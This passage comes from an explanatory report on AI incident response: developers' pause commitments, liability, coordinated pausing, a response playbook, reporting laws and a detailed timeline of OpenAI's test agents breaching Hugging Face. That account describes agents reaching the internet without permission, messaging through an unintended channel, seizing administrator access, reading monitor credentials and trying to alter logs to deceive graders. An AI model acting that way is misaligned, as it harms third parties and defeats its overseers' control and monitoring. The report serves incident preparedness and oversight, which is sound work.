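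By May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities fell well short of the danger thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place immediately, it promised to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime. The rule was therefore less absolute than some later reports suggested, though Anthropic still judged each model by its own danger, whatever competitors were doing.

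Anthropic dropped this approach in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It argued that the overall danger depends on several developers, and that if a careful developer paused alone, it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy, while those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow development without regulation.

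Critics replied that people had relied on the old promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but argues that the company broke promises and made future cooperation between companies and governments harder. On this view, part of a commitment's value is that rivals and lawmakers can plan around it, and they will trust the next one less. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change and was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, argues that such specific promises were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

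Anthropic's argument is stronger for training than for released models. A long pause in training could leave a company permanently behind its competitors, but restricting a released model for two days usually would not, and it removes a danger the company itself created. A developer could therefore accept Anthropic's reasoning about training and still make a firm promise to restrict released models.

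Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest. It contains two commitments to delay development and deployment, both limited to what it calls "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
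- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither commitment applies when the race is close and one competitor is careless, which is when commercial pressure is greatest. Anthropic remains free to pause in that case and says it would "strongly consider" doing so. In its April update, Anthropic (2026) said that version 3.0 had also left it free to pause, but that readers had found the text unclear.

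The definition soon mattered. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Even with the threshold met, the first commitment would apply only if there was clear evidence that competitors were far behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

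On 30 November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Scripps News and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* report that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

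A company without a binding pledge still accepted what Amodei called "costly delays" while competitors remained free to continue. OpenAI's pauses earlier in the year also weaken the claim that no company can slow down alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, although Amodei still considers a full halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading cannot show why investors bought, but it does not support the fear that they always punish caution. However, none of these delays took a working product away from customers, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do when a correction hurts its users.

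A voluntary policy also has weak protection against change. Anthropic's board must approve amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, but Anthropic may publish an amendment on the day it takes effect. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but the firm doesn't judge the outcomes. A developer that wanted to bind itself more tightly could promise 90 days' notice before weakening a rule. Anthropic was already considering further changes in November, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

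Laws that enforce published frameworks only partly solve the problem, because the company chooses what goes into the framework. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California's Senate Bill 53. A promise may therefore appear in a company's best-known policy but not in the one the state can enforce. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also by thezvi, reports a complaint from another critic, Nathan Calvin, that the compliance document contains no binding provisions on internal use of models. A reader judging a deployment plan should check which document contains the duty to restrict a live model.

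### Board duties, penalties and liability

Directors can strengthen a plan by making one committee responsible for it and requiring regular reports. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors also have a legal duty to try in good faith to oversee the company's central risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety.

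An AI company whose directors never discussed how to withdraw a dangerous model could face a similar claim. But shareholders must show bad faith, and a board that receives reports but makes a poor decision will usually escape liability. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose. That status protects directors who accept a loss for the sake of safety, but people harmed by a model cannot use it to force a withdrawal.

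Penalties work only if they outweigh what the company saves by waiting. If suspension costs $0.5 million an hour, keeping a suspect model running for one day saves $12 million. The fine for a violation of Senate Bill 53 is at most $1 million, which is less than the savings even if the company were certain to be fined. If regulators had a 25% chance of detecting the violation, the fine would need to exceed $48 million. Lawmakers can raise fines by tying them to revenue, but heavy fines may discourage companies from looking for problems. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by punishing concealment more severely than promptly reported incidents.

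Courts or regulators could also order a correction. A leaked bill drafted by Anthropic would let a federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request, halt a model that posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. *Риск за $1 млрд. и животът на 50 души*, a Bulgarian article based on Politico's reporting, adds that independent assessors would have 72 hours to report such a risk. The bill would protect companies against arbitrary orders by barring other federal agencies from halting a model, but its high threshold would leave most corrections to the developer.

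Liability makes a company pay for more of the harm it causes, as in the third row of the table above. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with safety legislation. But he thinks liability alone is insufficient. One reason is that no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, so a company facing only liability would weigh the largest harms little more heavily than bankruptcy.

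Company lawyers may also worry that restricting a model looks like an admission of fault. In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars plaintiffs from using fixes made after an injury to prove that a company was negligent or that its product was defective, though they may use them for some other purposes. Internal messages showing that staff knew of a danger and left the model running would usually be far more damaging than the restriction. A plan could explain this so that fear of a lawsuit does not delay a restriction.

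### Pooled insurance and coordinated pausing

Ordinary liability insurance pays a developer's victims after an incident. Insurance could also make it less expensive for a developer to suspend a model by covering the developer's own losses. The mutual insurer for US nuclear operators does something roughly similar, covering some of the cost of long accidental outages. An AI policy might start paying only after the first 12 hours of a suspension, so that the developer bears the cost of brief false alarms, and only if an independent expert agrees that the suspension was reasonable.

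The nuclear industry also pools liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each US operator buys about $500 million of insurance for a site. If an accident costs more, all operators must contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. This gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at other operators' sites.

A similar pool might make AI developers support a competitor's costly shutdown. It would be harder to run, because there are few frontier developers, there is little history to base premiums on, and the developers' models share many weaknesses. One jailbreak could affect most members' models in the same week. Insurance can also encourage carelessness unless the insurer inspects members and charges unsafe ones higher premiums.

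Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that developers stop together. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. The developers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions.

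Under this scheme, a developer that finds a danger does not simply lose its customers to a rival. Companies could adapt the scheme to released models by all turning off the affected feature for a week while they tested their own versions. The pause would need a clear scope, because a fault in one company's code should not stop a competitor's medical service. Companies might also avoid tests whose results could halt the whole industry, so the scheme would need independent testing or a rule requiring companies to run the tests.

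Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. Developers could instead agree to pause, appoint a common auditor whose findings trigger the pause, or be required by law to pause.

Agreements among competitors to withhold products may violate antitrust law, and in the United States a safety motive is not a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected their argument that competition itself was too dangerous to allow.

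To reduce the antitrust risk, each developer could publish its own rule for pausing and decide alone whether to follow it, though a court might still infer an agreement from earlier private discussions. An auditor could keep prices and product plans confidential, but a promise to obey the auditor would still be an agreement. A short pause limited to one dangerous feature would restrict competition less than a general halt and would be easier to defend. Companies can also ask the US Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, although a favourable answer does not prevent private lawsuits.

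A law that requires the pause, or expressly exempts it from antitrust rules, gives the firmest protection. A requirement would also bind companies that refuse to join. Until such a law exists, developers can prepare the parts that involve the least legal risk, such as a secure channel for warnings about specific faults and a commitment by each developer to test its own models when it receives a warning.

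### Whether a good plan encourages riskier releases

A company that trusts its ability to withdraw a model may release it sooner. Sam Peltzman (1975) similarly argued that drivers responded to safety equipment by driving more dangerously. Such a response could cancel the safety benefit if it were large enough.

Suppose a response plan prevents a share *r* of the harm from each incident, but leads the company to take risks that multiply the number of incidents by *k*. Total harm falls only if

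*k* × (1 − *r*) < 1.

If the plan prevents 80% of the harm, incidents would have to become five times as common before the plan did more harm than good. If it prevents only 5%, as it might once someone has received a pathogen design, an increase in incidents of just over 5% would be enough. The objection is therefore weak for continuing fraud, which a developer can interrupt, and strong for harm that the developer can do little to prevent once the model has answered.

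Direct evidence from AI companies is scarce, since nobody has compared the release decisions of similar developers with and without good plans. Some companies count on corrections when they decide to release a model. OpenAI has long defended gradual releases partly on the grounds that it learns from real use. Anthropic's 2025 case for its weapons safeguards relied partly on finding and blocking new jailbreaks quickly. Neither example shows that the company would have waited longer without the ability to make corrections. OpenAI was able to roll back the flattering GPT-4o update, but its review does not mention this as a reason for ignoring the testers' doubts.

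Anthropic's delay in November 2026 is evidence against this, because the company had an established response system and still postponed training and releases. Evidence from road safety is also mixed. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied US seat-belt laws and found that wider use of belts reduced deaths, with no significant evidence that drivers became more reckless. This offers limited reassurance about AI companies, because drivers risk their own lives, while a company can profit from an early release that endangers other people.

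A developer can benefit from a plan without using it to excuse a weak release. For irreversible harms, the people who approve a release should ask whether the remaining safeguards would be adequate if every later correction failed. For harms that a correction can interrupt, they could assume a response no faster than staff have achieved in tests. They should also record how much each release decision relied on the plan, which would give outsiders some of the evidence now missing from this debate.

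## Running the response in the first hours and days

In the first hours of an incident, staff must act on information that is incomplete and partly wrong. If the steps are written down in order, staff are less likely to skip one under pressure.

| Step | Choice | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the alarm | Restrict before checking, or after | Stopping at the first harmless explanation |
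| 2. Name an incident lead | A trained coordinator, or the engineer who knows the model best | Several teams each assume that another is in charge |
| 3. Preserve evidence | How much to save before acting | Counting on reproducing the behaviour later |
| 4. Contain | Which restriction is the narrowest that stops the harm | Isolating one account or machine when the agent can use others |
| 5. Assess severity | Rate the confirmed harm, or the plausible harm | Rating only confirmed harm, which is lowest at the start |
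| 6. Widen or narrow the restriction | What evidence would justify a change | Leaving the first restriction in place because nobody has to review it |
| 7. Find the cause | How sure to be before starting repairs | Accepting the first explanation that fits |
| 8. Remediate | Block the known route, or remove the underlying weakness | Treating containment as the cure |
| 9. Keep a decision log | How much detail to record under pressure | Recording actions but omitting decisions not to act |

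The steps overlap. Staff open the log at the first alarm, and a narrow restriction may take effect before anyone has finished checking.

### From the alarm to the first restriction

Suppose a developer sells a programming agent to businesses. At two in the morning, a monitor flags an account whose agent appears to be breaking into a hospital's computers. The analyst on shift puts the account on hold, a step staff can undo within minutes, and then investigates the alert. Hospitals hire security testers, so the customer may have permission. The customer's word is not enough, so the analyst should ask the hospital directly.

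The incident lead assigns the work and ensures that someone makes each decision on time. A coordinator usually does this better than the best engineer, who tends to get absorbed in the fault and lose track of everything else. The sample role table in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) makes an incident commander accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline. In that table, engineers do the work, and the commander consults the lawyers before taking a model offline. A developer that copies this arrangement should limit the time for consultation, or the commander will end up needing the lawyers' approval.

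In the hospital case, the evidence includes the conversation, the agent's commands and their results, any requests that the safeguards refused, and the account's login and payment records. Staff should also record the exact versions of the model, its instructions and its classifiers, because any of these may change within days. They should suspend automatic deletion of the account's data and store copies of the evidence where the agent cannot reach them.

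Saved records matter more for AI models than for ordinary software because a model can respond differently to the same request. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop raised this as an obstacle to investigations. If a harmful action occurs once in 1,000 attempts on average, an investigator who repeats the request 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it. The investigator would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

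Privacy rules may limit what staff can save. Microsoft warns that systems designed to protect privacy leave investigators with fewer records. If the customer keeps the conversations in its own storage, the developer has to ask the customer not to delete them, which is unlikely to help if the customer is the suspect. The developer would then have to rely on its own record of flags and connections. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* advises companies to reconcile evidence rules with their deletion schedules and privacy duties before an incident.

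Holding the account stops the agent from receiving new answers, but it may not stop the attack, because the agent may already have stolen passwords or installed software that runs without the model. The same NIST workshop concluded that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several tools and services. Staff should therefore revoke every credential the agent could have used on the developer's systems, and warn the hospital so it can do the same.

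### Judging the extent and finding the cause

A break-in at a company is level 2 on the severity scale given earlier. The lead should treat this one as level 3 until the hospital confirms that its clinical systems are safe, because a hospital provides an essential service. The lead should also set a time for the next rating, perhaps an hour later, because the first will be based on very little information.

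Meanwhile, analysts search other accounts for the same targets, tools and payment details. If they find 12 more accounts, the shift lead could cut network access for all agents except those of vetted customers. If they find none, the hold on one account may be enough. When imposing a wider restriction, the shift lead should record the condition for lifting it, such as having a classifier that catches the requests from all 13 accounts.

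A good way to test a suspected cause is to use it to predict something nobody has checked yet, and then check it. If a thief stole the customer's login, for instance, the records should show connections from unfamiliar places. The model's own explanation is weak evidence because it can be plausible but false. In the 2023 scenario about unrelated answers, the security team suspected an outside hacker, and a repair based on that theory would have left the danger in place.

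If the cause is a jailbreak, closing the account contains the incident but leaves the jailbreak working for everyone else. Remediation would mean updating the classifier, and staff can test the update on the saved conversation.

One person should keep the log, so that the lead doesn't have to. An entry might read:

> 02:40. The account has been on hold since 02:06. The customer claims this is an authorised test, and the hospital has not answered. We considered cutting network access for all unvetted agents, but the shift lead decided against it because no other account shows this behaviour. The next review is at 03:10.

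The rejected option is the most useful part of this entry because, if a second account appears at 03:00, the next shift can see at once that the reason for holding back no longer applies.

### When stopping the model would destroy evidence

Shutting down a machine can erase anything stored only in working memory, including running programs, temporary files and login sessions. Investigators may need these to learn what an agent was doing and where else it had access.

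For a hosted model, staff can often contain an incident without destroying evidence. Blocking customers' requests leaves the weights and stored conversations intact. Staff can also disconnect a machine from the network, or pause it and copy its memory, without switching it off. They should have these controls ready before an incident, because people under pressure use the ones they already know.

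If the only way to stop the harm would also erase evidence, the decision whether to copy the evidence first depends on how much harm would occur during the copying and whether it could be repaired later. If copying takes ten minutes and the incident costs $60,000 an hour, waiting costs $10,000, which is probably worth it for evidence that identifies the cause. At $20 million an hour, the same ten minutes cost over $3 million. If the harm could be irreversible, staff should stop the model at once and accept the loss of evidence. Microsoft likewise lists containment before investigation as a principle that carries over unchanged from ordinary incident response.

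Responders who delay may also lose evidence. OpenAI found that the models involved in the Hugging Face breach sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to deceive automated graders. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read, but another developer's logs might be less well protected.

### When watching an attacker would reveal more

When a developer closes an attacker's account, the attacker learns that they have been noticed. O'Brien and colleagues accept that it may sometimes be better to monitor the account before closing it. Monitoring could reveal the attacker's other accounts and victims, but the harm continues in the meantime, and the developer is now knowingly providing the service used to cause it.

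In an invented example, a fraudster runs 20 accounts, each stealing $10,000 an hour, and staff have found only one. Closing it would alert the fraudster and make the others harder to trace. Watching it for three hours lets it steal another $30,000 but has a 50% chance of exposing the other 19, which together steal $190,000 an hour. The expected saving is $95,000 for each hour that those 19 accounts would otherwise have kept running, so watching prevents more theft than it allows if they would have run for more than about 20 minutes longer.

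The answer changes if staff can find the other accounts without waiting. They should first search the developer's records of past use, which will be available unless customers have opted out of storage. Shared payment details or identical prompts may reveal the whole group. Staff may also be able to make the account harmless without closing it, for example by disconnecting its tools and making this look like a routine fault.

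If an attack threatens lives or could release a weapon design, staff should stop it rather than watch to learn more, because the harm, unlike a financial loss, can't be repaid even in principle. In other cases, the incident lead should write down what staff expect to learn by watching, set a deadline, and name an event that would end the watching early, such as an attempt on a new victim. There is much less reason to wait when an AI agent is acting on its own, because there is no hidden person to identify.

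### The response to the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for these tests. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages through an unintended channel and reaching the internet without permission |
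| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator access to a shared internal service. They take it offline and save its storage |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems, take credentials and download four private code repositories |
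| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
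| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models involved |

OpenAI discovered partly by accident that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI had found those credentials in files that its responders had preserved from an outside account used by the agents. If the responders had deleted the files, the two companies might have taken longer to make the connection.

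By then, according to OpenAI's first statement, Hugging Face had already stopped the break-in on its own systems and begun reconstructing what had happened. OpenAI's containment ended the agents' continuing attack on OpenAI's own systems and removed the chance of further attacks elsewhere.

On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created, blocked the test from running anywhere, and sharply reduced the research systems' network access. Three days later they reported that all work with the model family had stopped, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version still running with little traffic. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used accounts on four other services. Both discoveries came more than a week after containment began, which is a reason to keep searching after the obvious danger has passed.

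### What slowed OpenAI down

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The decision of 27 June was probably the most damaging. On-call staff had correctly identified where the activity came from, and hacking was expected in a hacking test, but they still needed to ask whether the agents had stayed within the systems they had permission to attack. Stopping earlier might not have prevented every later escape, but it would have given the company two weeks to investigate before the Hugging Face attack.

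The information also failed to reach the right people. Responders knew on 27 June that agents were using an internal service to pass messages. OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the message channel existed or what it meant. They treated the incident as a compromised piece of software, although it also involved a group of models working together in ways nobody had planned. With a decision log shared across teams, responders could have connected the two alerts.

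The early July repairs were therefore too narrow. Staff rebuilt the service and blocked the routes they knew about, but agents found another within about a day of the tests resuming. Some of these agents had trained while the earlier message channel was open. Rebuilding the software had not changed what the model had learned, and these agents set up a new channel. On 19 July, agents from a different model also found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

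Hugging Face's announcement gave OpenAI another chance to discover that its own agents were responsible, because it described a break-in by an AI agent and OpenAI was running agents built to break into computer systems. OpenAI sensibly asked whether it was a victim, but not whether it was the cause, which it discovered four days after the disclosure. The attack had already ended, so the delay did not prolong it, but in those four days Hugging Face had no explanation and the agents were free to continue inside OpenAI.

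On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first move to stop the tests. In that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool, and took control of an underlying machine. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff who receive a severe alert from the monitors that read its models' reasoning are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under a similar rule on 19 July, staff would have been expected to pause the tests by about 12:35, roughly two hours before the agents read the secrets.

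The responders did get one thing right that day when they began stopping the tests before they had a full explanation or knew of any link to Hugging Face.

Outsiders have examined the attack more closely than the response. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period ended six days before the alert that led to containment. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its findings while assisting OpenAI's lawyers. The account of what staff knew and decided therefore comes largely from OpenAI. The company admits that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and it is still reviewing its procedures. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as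 an Incident Response Failure* (2026) adds that OpenAI's report leaves open what standards and controls the industry should adopt.

### What carries over to a deployed model

OpenAI argues that its commercial safeguards would have caught this behaviour. In experiments after the incident, the instructions and surrounding software from its products reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. An automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the recorded runs it checked. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, obtained with hindsight. They also apply less to vetted security customers who use a model with some safeguards removed, since those conditions are closer to the test's.

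Several of the delays could easily recur with a deployed model. An analyst could accept that an agent belongs to a legitimate customer and forget to check whether it has exceeded the customer's permission. Staff could withdraw a model from the main service but overlook a copy at a cloud partner, much as OpenAI overlooked a version with little traffic. A developer searching its records after someone else's incident should look for the victim's name the same day.

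Stopping a deployed agent would be harder. OpenAI took more than five hours to begin halting an internal test, even though it could do so without interrupting any customer. A deployed agent may be running for thousands of businesses, on machines that the developer cannot inspect, with credentials that only the customers can revoke. The developer therefore needs a way to reach those customers at night and a message telling them which credentials to change.

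### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents of this kind: NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They use the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines two kinds of event:

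- In an **SI control incident**, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task, or the measures that keep them under human oversight.
- An **SI control near-miss** does not become a control incident but presents a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The Hugging Face breach fits the first definition, because OpenAI had told the agents to attack test targets, not another company. The activity that staff let continue on 27 June would probably also have counted as a control incident, because agents had gained administrator access the day before. If OpenAI's plan had included these definitions, it would have had a clearer reason to stop the activity then.

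People can disagree about what counts as "significant". The agencies tell organisations to set their own severity scores, and they list a common scale as future work.

| Practice | What the agencies recommend | Fit with a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Limit each agent's access and contact with other agents; build a fast way to stop it | Partial: customers decide much of what their agents can reach |
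| 2. Staff readiness | Score severity, run drills, accept outside reports, use independent auditors | Good |
| 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, its software, the machine and the network; plant decoys that reveal an escaped agent | Partial: the developer may see only requests and answers |
| 4. Reliable monitors | Attack the monitors to find faults; keep agents away from logs | Good |
| 5. Evidence | Save weights, environments, logs and refused actions; have people, and models from another family, check key facts | Partial: conversations may be deleted or in customers' hands |
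| 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, revoke credentials | Partial: pausing similar agents could cut off every customer |
| 7. Verified recovery | Rebuild from trusted copies and prove that the new controls would catch the incident | Good, though customers will press for speed |
| 8. Affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised; share timelines and transcripts | Good, within the limits of customers' privacy |
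| 9. Government | Meet legal reporting duties, then volunteer further information | Good, though the legal duties may differ |
| 10. The public | Share details as early as feasible, where appropriate | Good |

Two of the agencies' proposals address problems that OpenAI encountered. One is "training-safe recovery", which National Law Review describes as resuming training without reinforcing the behaviour behind the incident or making it harder to detect. The agencies also want shutdown policies to cover monitor failures and tampering as well as misbehaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

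CISA said the guidance is aimed particularly at agents that are not yet deployed and have reduced safeguards, though the agencies add that it "may also apply to deployers". Its definitions fit a deployed agent that deletes a customer's database without permission, but they leave out most of the dangers that deployment corrections are meant to address. They exclude the espionage campaign that misused Claude Code, because attackers directed the model. They would probably exclude a jailbreak that extracts weapons advice for the same reason. OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users also falls outside them, because no agent broke its limits.

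TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, objects that the guidance excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. It also notes that the recommended monitoring omits the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga has an interest in the subject, but this omission matters to customers, because their own login records may be the only evidence that an agent did not write. Excluding prompt injection is easier to defend, because ordinary cybersecurity guidance already covers attacks by outsiders. But a responder will often not know at first whether an attacker was involved, so the first steps should be the same in either case.

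### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

The Coalition for Secure AI, part of the standards consortium OASIS Open, released its framework on 18 November 2025, according to the consortium's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). The framework is mainly for security teams at organisations that use AI, and most of its detailed playbooks cover attacks on AI systems, such as corrupted training data and prompt injection. The agencies' guidance covers incidents in which the AI system itself is the source of the trouble.

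The older framework fits a deployed model better in some ways. Its list of incidents includes harmful outputs, declining accuracy, bias and misuse such as AI-assisted fraud, so it would cover both the flattering update and the espionage campaign. A developer can also apply its containment measures to a live service: disable tools, return to an earlier model, limit the rate of requests, tighten filters or require human approval. The framework also separates containment from remediation and recovery.

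The agencies give much stronger advice on agents that resist control. They expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, and they recommend testing whether an agent could attack its own monitors. A developer of deployed agents could use the coalition's incident types and containment measures in its playbooks. For any agent that can act without step-by-step approval, the developer could add the agencies' rules on evidence, similar agents and monitor tampering.

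NIST may eventually bring the two approaches together. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise SP 800-61 for AI, with one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

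## Notifying authorities, other developers and the public

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and told Hugging Face the same day. It took far longer to tell the Australian government about unauthorised access that had occurred a month earlier, and it sent that notice to a public mailbox. AI incident-reporting laws did not clearly require either notice, because they cover reports to regulators and mostly concern much greater harm. A plan therefore has to cover both the notices the law requires and those that would help someone else limit the damage.

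### What the law requires

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law on reporting incidents that involve the most capable models. A large developer will usually have to follow all four. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the company is based.

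The state laws share almost the same definitions. They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the California law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and New York and Illinois use the same list:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
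- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as weapons assistance or an unsupervised cyberattack.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

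The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. The deadlines in days come from a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow as one way to show that they comply with the Act.

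| Law | In effect | Who receives the report | Deadline | If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Written response procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovering the incident | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Yes, for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | An office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | As in California | Yes, for large developers |
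| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | As in California | Yes, for large developers, from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Since August 2025 | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No separate deadline | Procedures for tracking, documenting and reporting incidents |

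The codified California statute, as published by Counsel Stack, has the same 15-day and 24-hour limits as the enacted bill. New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, published by the law firm Wiley. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms the 72-hour limit in Illinois, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the duty to write a framework starts a year after the rest of the law.

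The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets four deadlines for a developer's initial incident report: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the first two deadlines and attributes them to the AI Act, but the five-day limit appears only in the Code.

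The Commission's separate draft guidance on serious incidents under Article 73 of the Act covers only high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The duty on developers of general-purpose models is in Article 55, so a planner who searches for "serious incident" may follow the wrong rules.

When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. In New York and Illinois, it starts when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if nobody has formally declared one, so delaying the declaration doesn't extend the deadline. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident, which leaves more room to dispute the start date.

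None of these laws requires a full incident response plan that specifies who may restrict a model and how quickly. The state laws come closest, requiring developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework that covers "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". California and Illinois require the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" this, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a detailed description of how the developer "handles" it. A paragraph promising a prompt investigation might be enough in California but would be risky in New York.

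New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation, including a failure to report, and up to $3 million for each later one. Frontier developers with less revenue have the same duty to report but don't face these penalties.

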